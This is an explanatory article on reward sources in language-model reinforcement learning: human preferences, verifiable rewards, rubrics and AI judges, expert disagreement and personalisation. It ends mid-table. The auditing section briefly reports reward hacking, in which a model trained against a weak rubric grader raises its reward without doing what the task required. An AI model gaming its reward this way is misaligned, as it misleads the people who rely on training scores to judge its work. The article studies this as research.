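# Will Reinforcement Learning Stay Dependent on Human Feedback? Expert Taste, Edge Cases and Simulated Environments

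## Where the reward comes from and what dependence on people means

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

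In the early 2020s the reward usually came from a second model that developers had trained on human judgements, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since then programs and AI judges have taken over much of the grading, often in simulated workplaces where a model practises on copies of office software. Researchers and companies disagree about how far this can go. Some expect that the reward will still have to depend on human judgement, because quality in many fields is a matter of taste and nobody can foresee every situation a model will meet. Others expect that automatic graders can learn to judge anything a person can.

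### How scored attempts change a model

Suppose a finance team gives a model a ledger of several thousand sales and refunds and asks for a quarterly sales report in a spreadsheet, with revenue by region, a total, and a one-line comment on the largest change since last quarter. Barber and Denain use a very similar example in an FAQ on reinforcement learning environments published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They define the environment as the actions open to the model (reading a range of cells, writing a formula) together with the files and software that determine what those actions do. A task is one assignment inside the environment, made up of an instruction and a grader that checks whether, or how far, the model's attempt met that instruction. One spreadsheet environment can contain hundreds of tasks.

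Companies use different terms. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody divides an environment into "worlds" (the files and messages of an imagined company), "apps" (clones of office software) and "tasks". Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. He calls the grader a verifier, as many papers do.

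In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the spreadsheet case around Microsoft Excel. Each rollout, or complete attempt at a task, runs in its own isolated workspace so that parallel attempts cannot overwrite one another. When the model stops, the system opens the edited workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the result with a reference workbook.

The next step turns rewards into changes in the model. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead runs the same task several times and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

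advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model produces four sales reports, and the grader gives 1 to a report whose figures are all correct and 0 to any other. If only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for the first report and −0.58 for each of the others. The algorithm then makes every token (word fragment) of the first rollout more likely and every token of the other three less likely. It also caps the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Because the whole rollout shares one advantage, the algorithm reinforces unnecessary steps on the way to the correct report as much as useful ones.

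If all four reports fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several people Barber and Denain interviewed at environment startups and AI developers wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A grader that scores every report too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. The update uses only the order of the reports and the relative gaps between their scores. Human judgement can enter this part of training in two ways: through the choice of tasks, and through whatever enabled the grader to rank the four sales reports.

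### Graders for the same report

One way to get that ability is to ask people to compare reports. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, some of whose work was to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

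P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives one sales report a 2 and another a 1, the formula predicts that a person would choose the first about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 points raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The contractors' rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so even in the method named after human feedback, the reward model scored the rollouts. It approximated human judgement fairly well. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in a separate test reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time.

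Developers turn to preferences where no answer is simply correct. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the reward model then reduces helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste to one number, which also reflects the annotator's culture and the interface they used. An analyst may pick one sales report over another because the other has a wrong total or a cluttered layout, or because the analyst likes longer comments, and the recorded preference looks the same in each case.

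A program can do the grading instead if somebody supplies a way to check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where the program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the grading program runs unit tests.

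For spreadsheets, the program can compare cells. Chi and colleagues collected threads from ExcelForum, a public help site, in which one user had posted a workbook with a problem and others had discussed solutions. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex carried out each task in Excel and saved the result as the reference workbook, and fixed rules discarded workbooks with errors. Training against these references, together with a purpose-built set of spreadsheet tools, raised a small open model from 12.0% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench, a public test that also draws on forum questions. Forum users had written the problems and proposed the solutions, so the paper's description of the pipeline as running without human experts is true only of hired experts.

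Cell matching would establish whether the regional figures in the sales report are right. It is little help in judging the comment or the layout, and it may fail a sound report that arranges the figures differently. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes this as the general difficulty with open-ended work, where many outputs can be valid and an output can satisfy one part of a request while missing another.

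The usual answer is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that an AI judge (a language model acting as grader) checks an attempt against. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 this way in a simulated customer-support department at a fictional seller of PC parts. Domain experts wrote the tasks and the criteria. The model made 16 attempts at each task, an AI judge checked each final response criterion by criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met. One pass over 1,000 tasks raised the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%, where passing meant meeting every criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tested a looser arrangement, in which the judge gets the whole weighted list and returns one overall score.

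The choice of grader can change which report the model learns to imitate. For example, a rubric might have five equally weighted criteria: the regional figures match the ledger, the total equals the sum of the regions, the cells contain live formulas, the comment names the largest change, and the report fits on one page. Here is how both graders score the same four invented reports, with the advantage in brackets.

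| Report | Cell-matching program | Five-item rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. All figures right; runs to three pages, no comment | 1 (+1.73) | 0.6 (+0.45) |
| 2. Ignores refunds in one region; otherwise excellent | 0 (−0.58) | 0.8 (+1.34) |
| 3. Wrong figures typed in by hand; one page, good comment | 0 (−0.58) | 0.4 (−0.45) |
| 4. Half finished, on one page | 0 (−0.58) | 0.2 (−1.34) |

With this rubric, training most strongly reinforces a report with a wrong revenue figure. Giving the first criterion four times the weight of each of the others fixes this, because report 1 then scores 0.75 and report 2 scores 0.5. The AI judge applied the criteria correctly both times, so the error was in the rubric. Correcting it took someone who knew that a finance team cares more about a wrong number than about a report running to a second page.

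### From chat to office work

These methods arrived in roughly the order above, and the later ones did not replace the earlier ones. RLHF dominated the period that led to ChatGPT. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. According to Lambert, who worked on it, OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. The rest of the industry soon followed. Lambert adds that such reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

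Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, called the general pattern the "verifier's law", according to Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. Barber and Denain then found growing demand for enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or building a pivot table. A program can check only some of this work, so rubrics have become more important. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based training as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

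By late 2026 developers were generating entire workplaces. *OfficeTown* (2026) simulates organisations in which artificial professionals with roles and permissions send one another requests, review the results and ask for revisions. Training tasks come from this ongoing work. The *OfficeTown* benchmark is still "expert-informed", so people remain partly involved.

### The two claims

Foody makes the boldest case for lasting dependence, arguing that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains." By the frontier he means work that the best current models cannot yet do reliably, which is also the work that developers most want to train on. A useful grader has to separate good attempts from bad ones on those tasks. Foody doubts that a model can write the criteria that would expose its own mistakes. He says it might get half of them right, which is too noisy to train on. If his argument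 holds, models will still need human graders as they improve, because each new model has its own frontier. He allows some exceptions. Mathematics has clean answers, an attacking agent can test a defending one in cyber defence, and some code needs no human grader. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written.

Taste is one ground for the claim, because practitioners can often tell better work from worse without being able to state the rule. An experienced finance director, for example, can tell which of two accurate sales reports the board will read. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste*, Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which supplies human data and environments to AI labs, names RLHF as the key method for teaching taste. The article gives the example of poets comparing a very large number of pairs of AI-written poems. Ben Huffman,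 whose company Contra connects creative professionals with AI developers, does not believe that a model can have taste at all.

The other reason for depending on people is the edge case, a rare or unforeseen situation that the tasks and graders do not cover. Foody says that grading a slide deck properly requires anticipating perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. In the sales report, one region might switch currency mid-quarter. If no training ledger contains a currency switch, even a flawless grader never gets the chance to penalise a model for mishandling it. The two reasons are independent, because automating taste would not fill the gaps in the tasks, and a complete set of tasks would be of limited use with a grader that cannot recognise good work.

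The opposing claim is that anything people can judge can be turned into an automatic grader. Few people state it that strongly, but Wolfe comes close in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, arguing that detailed rubrics make reinforcement learning workable "even in highly subjective domains". According to Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, many people in the industry wrongly believe something similar, that a model made smart enough through rubrics and benchmarks will reason its way to tasteful work.

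Some developers are in effect testing the claim. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a Chinese model family from Xiaomi, describes a pipeline in which one agent plans an office environment, another explores it and writes tasks that suit its contents, and a further process refines the rubrics. An earlier version of the model then grades the rollouts. The pipeline has produced thousands of environments.

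This side has a good precedent in RLHF, which turned the rankings of 40 contractors into a grader that worked on prompts they had never ranked. The mechanism is also plausible. Lambert notes that judging is far easier than producing for both people and models, so a model might recognise a good report before it can reliably write one. That counts against Foody's comparison with pupils marking their own homework. *Rubrics as Rewards* also reports encouraging results, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, over common ways of using an AI judge without such rubrics. This shows that rubrics help an AI judge in medicine, but it doesn't show that a model can write good criteria for work beyond its own ability.

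Sources disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states in its subtitle that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, whereas Foody calls a half-wrong rubric unworkable. Both could be right if they mean different kinds of error. If a grader's mistakes are random, better reports still score higher on average, so the model still improves, but more slowly. But if the grader consistently favours long comments, the model learns to write them.

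Mercor, Surge and Contra are among the most vocal in arguing that reinforcement learning will stay dependent on people, and all three earn money when AI developers pay for human judgement. Surge also published *Corecraft*, which lists expert-written rubrics among three properties "consistent with" its gains but does not show that the gains required experts. The companies' claim may still be true, and they see more of what the labs buy than most outsiders do. Lambert, who has worked on training open models, supports it independently, calling preference data so rich a source that it is hard to replace. Model developers have the opposite financial interest, since automatic graders would spare them the expense of human judgement.

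The sellers do not all agree, either. Chen expects models with taste "very soon". Heiner thinks people will still be needed then, because AI built to serve humans requires humans to say what they want from it. Heiner's argument differs from Foody's because it depends on whose wishes count rather than on who judges better, so it would still hold if a model judged sales reports better than any accountant.

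### Scoring, specifying and auditing

People can do at least three jobs in this process. Scoring means judging outputs during training, as when an analyst reads and marks four sales reports. Specifying means defining tasks and criteria beforehand, such as choosing the ledger, deciding that refunds count and setting the weights. Auditing means checking afterwards whether the reward tracked what the finance team wanted, for instance by having an accountant read the highest-scoring reports. One person may do more than one job. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mercor's experts both specify and score, since they write rubrics in consultation with colleagues and use them to grade model responses.

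The training runs described so far divide the work differently:

| Training run | Scores the rollouts | Specifies what counts as good | Evidence that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Reward model fitted to contractors' rankings | Contractors, following OpenAI's instructions | Contractors' ratings on new prompts, plus public tests |
| Chi and colleagues | Program that compares cells | Forum users, through coding agents | Spreadsheet benchmarks, one of them verified by 20 experts |
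| Mehta and colleagues | AI judge | Domain experts | Held-out tasks with expert rubrics, plus outside benchmarks |

No person scores the rollouts in any of the three, probably because there are too many. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would yield some 9.2 million outputs. Mehta and colleagues ran a far smaller experiment and still had 16,000 rollouts to grade. If "dependent on human feedback" means that people must mark each attempt, reinforcement learning has not been dependent on it since at least InstructGPT.

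The work of specifying tasks and rubrics grows with the number of tasks, not the number of rollouts, and a rubric that takes an expert a day to write can be used to grade thousands of attempts. In the *Corecraft* run, then, training did not depend on people for scoring, but it depended heavily on them for specifying tasks and rubrics. The *MiMo-V2.6* pipeline also uses models for much of this specification, although its agents start from a survey of common professional tasks, which people already do.

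Learned graders can also become outdated. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a model that has since improved, so the iterative version of its method keeps retraining the reward model on fresh outputs. Whether this retraining requires new human judgements depends on where the labels come from. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a rule that checked answers. For a reward model of taste, the obvious source is another round of human comparisons.

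Auditing gets less attention than the other jobs, perhaps because a training run can finish without it. Foody says that Mercor takes ten rollouts from the model it wants to improve, scores them, and has automated checks and human reviewers confirm that the scores match the goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason for these checks. When training used a weak grader, rewards rose, but a stronger reference panel applying the same rubrics did not confirm the gains. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Lambert says that outsiders mostly cannot run such checks on commercial models, because companies keep their data and much of their labelling guidance private.

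A stronger model can audit a weaker grader without a person, but we also need a reason to trust the stronger model's judgement. *MiMo-V2.6* notes a version of this problem: consistency alone does not show that a rubric captures task completion. Four AI judges might agree that the second sales report is the best of the batch even though it leaves out refunds, an omission the finance team would notice.

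## Why taste is hard to score automatically

A program can check whether a sales report leaves out refunds, but it is less clear what it should check to tell which of two accurate reports the board will read, which of two landing pages better suits a company, or whether a short story is good. People who make these judgements for a living are often confident in them but only sometimes agree with each other.

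### The verifier's law

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other work is harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Under Wei's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

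He breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is (objective truth), checking one takes seconds (speed), many can be checked at once (scale), the result of the check closely tracks real quality (low noise), and it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem (continuous reward). The table applies these conditions to three tasks.

| Condition | Maths problem with a known answer | Landing page for a software company | Short story |
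| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Yes | In part: a dead link is wrong for everyone, a dark background is not | Very little beyond spelling and basic consistency |
| Speed | Under a second | Seconds for links and colour contrast, longer for the overall look | As long as it takes to read |
| Scale | Thousands at once | Unlimited for program checks, otherwise limited by the supply of designers | Limited by the supply of readers |
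| Low noise | Nearly, though a faulty derivation can reach the right number | Good for program checks, poor for style | Poor, and it depends on who reads |
| Continuous reward | Right or wrong, but averaging over many problems gives a graded score | Easy until two pages pass every check | Possible through comparisons, if readers rank alike |

The short story does badly on every criterion, but some of these failures matter more than others. Speed and scale are only a problem if a person does the reading, since an AI judge can read thousands of stories in an afternoon, even if its judgments are questionable. A continuous reward is also possible, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns comparisons into scores. The remaining problems are objective truth and noise. Faster computers don't help with objective truth, which Wei defines as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are.

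Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing beforehand. Writing an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Sometimes this only helps a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers but not all of them. So preparation can change a landing page's place in the table, and a good part of the dispute over taste is about how much it can do so.

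### Audience, time and tacit knowledge

A shared standard is hard to set because quality depends on the audience and the use, standards change over time, qualified people legitimately disagree, and experts can't state everything they know. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

Audience is probably the easiest problem to deal with. Castello Branco (2026), in *Ending AI Slop*, points out that the same slide could be excellent for a startup and completely inappropriate for a finance firm. She founded Taste Labs, which works with AI developers on subjective fields such as design and writing. She proposes writing the audience, the situation and the date into the task before anyone judges the result.

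That works when the person writing the task knows who the audience is and what it likes. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied how much fiction readers differ. They took 1,471 stories that 101 readers had rated in earlier studies and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability and how much the mood varies. Then they trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. When they clustered the readers by the features that mattered most in these models, they found two groups. One, made up mostly of lay readers, gave weight to readability and elaborate sentences. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, which gave more weight to thematic range, rhythm and shifts of mood. The clustering used no information about who was an expert. A reward model trained on the first group's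 ratings would probably mark down many stories that the second group admires.

Standards of taste also change over time. Castello Branco notes that good design today differs from good design five years ago, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Lambert observes that preferences also drift over shorter periods, during and after labelling, and depend on how the question is framed. For example, in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers who learned that they had preferred an AI's text to a human's began to question their own criteria for good writing, although the text had not changed. A grader of taste therefore needs new evidence from time to time, unlike a grader of arithmetic.

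The fourth obstacle is tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and treated it as a limit on automation, because programmers needed explicit rules to write down.

An editor who can't say why one opening paragraph works can still pick it out of a pair, and a reward model can learn from the choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap between recognising something and putting it into words as the motivation for learning from human feedback. Tacit knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for rubrics, which somebody has to write, than for preference data. Experts can also learn to articulate more than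 they do at first. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts*, a paper on how to study everyday judgements, recommends cognitive task analysis, a method for uncovering how experts think through a task, because simply asking them isn't enough.

### How often experts agree

Legitimate disagreement is the obstacle that researchers have measured best. The figures are lower than one might expect from professionals.

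In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and most cases had two graders. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. HealthBench's own analysis reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because it gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

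Differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement doesn't come from a few harsh graders. Medical specialty also makes little difference. Missing information matters more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as where nothing was. Some of the apparent difference of opinion therefore comes from badly specified tasks, which a better task writer could fix. But this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so it's impossible to tell how much of it comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

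Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals judge whole pieces of work. This OpenAI benchmark contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, care plans and sales forecasts. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared deliverables from models and people without knowing which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is, and 0.5 for a tie:

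agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|), where H₁ and H₂ are two experts' verdicts on the same work

Agreement among the GDPval experts was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is close to the rate among the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT. The measures differ slightly, but neither professional experience nor an hour of study seems to raise agreement much above 70%. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, where agreement might well be lower.

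Visual design is even harder to score. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to choose the screen they preferred in each of the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 72% on forms but only 54–57% on login pages, camera screens and media players.

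*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how trained writers and ordinary readers judge fiction. AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing the source. On writing quality, the trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance), while the general readers barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.08. On faithfulness to the author's style, the kappas were 0.58 and 0.10.

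The groups also had opposite preferences when the models worked from instructions and examples alone. Trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI passages, where 1 would mean no preference. General readers preferred the AI passages, at 1.82. A developer who hired general readers to grade fiction would have trained a model towards prose that the experts disliked. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, but fine-tuning even one of these on an author's complete works reversed the experts' preference. They chose its passages over the human ones for quality 58% of the time, and general readers did so 70% of the time. Agreement among the trained readers on quality rose to 0.67. Expert taste in writing is evidently more than personal whim, and a model can learn to satisfy much of it from books, without anyone scoring its attempts.

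In an interview with Weights & Biases, Edwin Chen of Surge AI calls agreement between annotators a flawed metric for complex work such as poetry, and says that checkboxes don't make a great poem. He has a point, because an easy way to get raters to agree about poems is to ask something trivial, such as whether a poem rhymes. But without any agreement, it is hard to tell a rater with unusual taste from a careless one. Chen also argues, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, that taste and human judgement determine which models lead the industry. His company had passed $1 billion in revenue, earned largely by supplying that judgement.

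### What happens to a split vote

Suppose 100 raters compare two styles of landing page, and 60 prefer style A while 40 prefer style B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this split when the sigmoid of the reward gap equals 0.6, so that

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

So far the reward model has recorded the raters' views accurately, but some of that information is lost in the next step. A model that maximises its average reward without restraint gives everyone style A, however small the gap, because every page in style B lowers the average. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a 51–49 split has the same result, and calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

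In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of training with this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here π_base(y) is how often the starting model produces response y, π*(y) is how often the trained model does, and β is how hard training pushes towards reward. If the starting model uses both styles equally, the trained model uses style A 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, but 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. If the starting model already used style A 80% of the time, the trained model would use it 86% of the time at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias persists even with a perfect reward model. They propose a different penalty that encourages variety, and in tests on two small models it brought the output 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

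Matching the raters' proportions would still leave many people without the style they prefer. If the model picks A for a random 60% of users and B for the rest, only 52% of users get their preferred style (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everybody A satisfies 60%. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about which style each user prefers.

Pooling can also favour a style that most raters don't like best. Suppose there is also a plain style C, and the 60 raters rank the styles A, C, B while the other 40 rank them C, B, A. Style A beats each rival by 60 to 40. Style C loses to A but beats B unanimously, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for A. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry, given full data and a flexible enough reward model, ranks responses by this average, as does the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Style C therefore gets the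 highest reward, even though most raters prefer A. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, and in that case A comes first. Whether developers store every vote or only the majority verdict can therefore determine which style the model learns to produce.

### Keeping the rater attached to the label

Castello Branco proposes recording who each rater is, what they like, why, and in what circumstances, instead of pooling their judgements. She suggests attaching something like a "preference vector" to every judgement. The model could then learn that some people prefer A and others B, without treating either group as mistaken. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same case for language models generally.

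She doesn't specify what the vector would look like, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a workable version. Training produces a small set of shared reward functions and a separate set of weights for each rater. One function might reward bold, dark pages and another quiet, light ones, and each rater's own reward is a weighted mix of the two. Developers may not need to know who supplied each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns such reward functions from anonymous judgements and then fits them to a new user with a few comparisons.

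The gains from personalisation so far are modest. Peng and colleagues trained one scoring model per designer and tested it on choices by the same designer that it had not seen. These models were right 60.2% of the time, against 57.5% for a model trained on all 20 designers' choices, which had twenty times as much data. Beating a model with so much more data is impressive, but 60% is still not far from the 50% expected from guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that giving a reward model the user's raw profile isn't enough to capture their preferences, so the profile needs further processing. Personalised training still needs human input, but of a different kind. Someone has to find out what each user likes, though the user may be able to supply that with a few clicks.

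### What an agreement ceiling means for a grader

When experts disagree, no grader can match all of them. On the 60–40 landing page, a grader does best by always predicting "A", which matches a randomly chosen rater's verdict 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters agree only 52% of the time, so the grader can match raters more often than they match each other, but it can't exceed 60%.

The same reasoning limits how well any automated grader can score on GDPval. If we ignore ties, expert agreement of 70.8% means that a perfect grader would match a random expert between 71% and 82% of the time. The lower figure applies if the experts are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, and the upper one if they split in the same uneven proportion on every comparison. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, so it had some room to improve, but less than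 the full gap to 100%.

This ceiling also applies to people, since a newly hired expert would match a colleague only about 71% of the time. Low agreement alone is therefore not a reason to prefer human graders to automatic ones, but it does make claims of superhuman grading hard to assess. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another, and they attribute this to the panel's consistency rather than better judgement.

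A grader fitted to one person avoids the disagreement between people, but its accuracy is limited by that person's own consistency. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas discuss, pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsy twice reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Taste in landing pages is unlikely to be much more consistent, and some of the DesignPref designers changed their answers while deciding.

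Random grading errors mostly just slow learning down, so a 70% ceiling is less damaging to training than it sounds. Cases where experts are evenly divided are a bigger problem. Their judgments provide no direction, so any consistent bias in the grader, such as one toward dark backgrounds, decides what the model learns.

### Breaking the judgement into parts

The most practical response to these difficulties is to avoid scoring "good design" as a whole. Castello Branco uses the example of making a web page that fits a company's brand. The company's designers have already chosen colours, typefaces, spacing, textures and animation, so a developer can extract those choices as a specification. Without one, an AI judge asked whether a page is on brand has to guess what the brand means. An agent makes a new page that follows the brand without copying the existing one, and the grader compares the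 new page with the specification, not with the original. A program can check observable constraints, such as whether the page uses the approved colours, while people judge style, fit and creativity.

She treats disagreement differently in the two halves. If two experts disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text below it, one of them has probably made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether the page is attractive, both labels are worth keeping. She also wants experts to say exactly what is wrong and link each comment to the code responsible, so that the feedback shows the model which feature they meant.

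Decent evidence suggests that narrower questions get more consistent answers. *RubricsTree* (2026) tested automatic grading of AI health assistants against a panel of six experts. Replacing general principles with a tree of yes-or-no questions raised agreement with the panel from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that items written for a specific medical case gave more reproducible results than several broad ratings of the whole consultation. But while splitting up a judgement helps a lot with vagueness, it helps much less with borderline cases. HealthBench also uses separate yes-or-no criteria, and its physicians still disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

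How much work is left for people depends on whether someone has already made the contested choices. Peng and colleagues collected 1,378 written explanations of pairs on which designers were almost evenly divided. The designers disagreed about how much to show on one screen, light or dark themes, decorative images, and how strongly to emphasise a single action. A program can measure nearly all of these, but it can't decide whether a screen should have five items or fifteen. A brand guide settles many such questions because a company's designers have already answered them, so with decomposition designers spend their time writing specifications instead of scoring results.

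A short story has no brand guide, but an editor could still specify the length, the point of view and a list of clichés to avoid. A program or AI judge could check all of these, yet a story could pass every check and still be dull. Another could be excellent because it breaks one of the rules. Castello Branco acknowledges that great creative work often departs from established patterns on purpose.

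*Personalized RewardBench* gives a rough estimate of how much the best response to an everyday request to an AI assistant depends on the user's personal preferences. Reward models given no information about the user picked the response that suited that user 70–75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because people share many standards, such as clear structure. The paper attributes the remaining gap of over 20 points to personal preference. By that estimate, general standards account for about half of the possible improvement over chance. The personal share is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately focuses on users' individual needs, but it could easily be larger for fiction.

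Castello Branco believes that human taste is still well ahead of any AI judge, and that developers should buy a little excellent expert data rather than a lot of mediocre data. Her company, Taste Labs, works with more than a thousand experts and profits if developers take that advice. The brand example is a design for a training environment, and no results have been reported from a model trained in it. She acknowledges that AI labs often don't tell Taste Labs what effect its data had.

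## Turning expert judgement into rubrics

Narrow questions help a grader only if they are the right ones, and experts often struggle to list those in the abstract. But many can look at a piece of work and explain what is wrong with it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that a team at the investment company Vanguard built around this ability. The team trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A financial firm's documents are full of regulatory and in-house terms that customers don't use, so the wording of a query can determine whether the search finds the right page. Specialists can tell a good rewrite from a bad one, but they don't have time to grade every attempt in a training run.

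### From a hundred judgements to a reward

The method starts with about 100 pairs, each with a question and a rewrite. The team picked them to cover a range of quality, including rewrites that copied the question and searches that missed the answer. For each pair, an expert grades the passages the search returned 0, 1 or 2 for how well they answer the question. The expert then gives reasons by grading the rewrite itself on four aspects.

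Those four aspects become the rubric. The team gives each one a weight and a short description of what earns a 0, a 1 or a 2, then puts the list in an AI judge's prompt. Before training, the team compares the judge's scores with the experts' grades and checks that the judge ranks good rewrites above weak ones. The judge then scores every rollout during training, and the experts no longer need to grade.

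The rubric score is a weighted sum:

rubric score = Σ (weight × grade / 2)

Suppose a user asks when the company that makes the iPhone first paid a dividend. Using the paper's weights, a judge might grade two possible rewrites as follows. The grades are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | "Apple first dividend" | "Apple dividend" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
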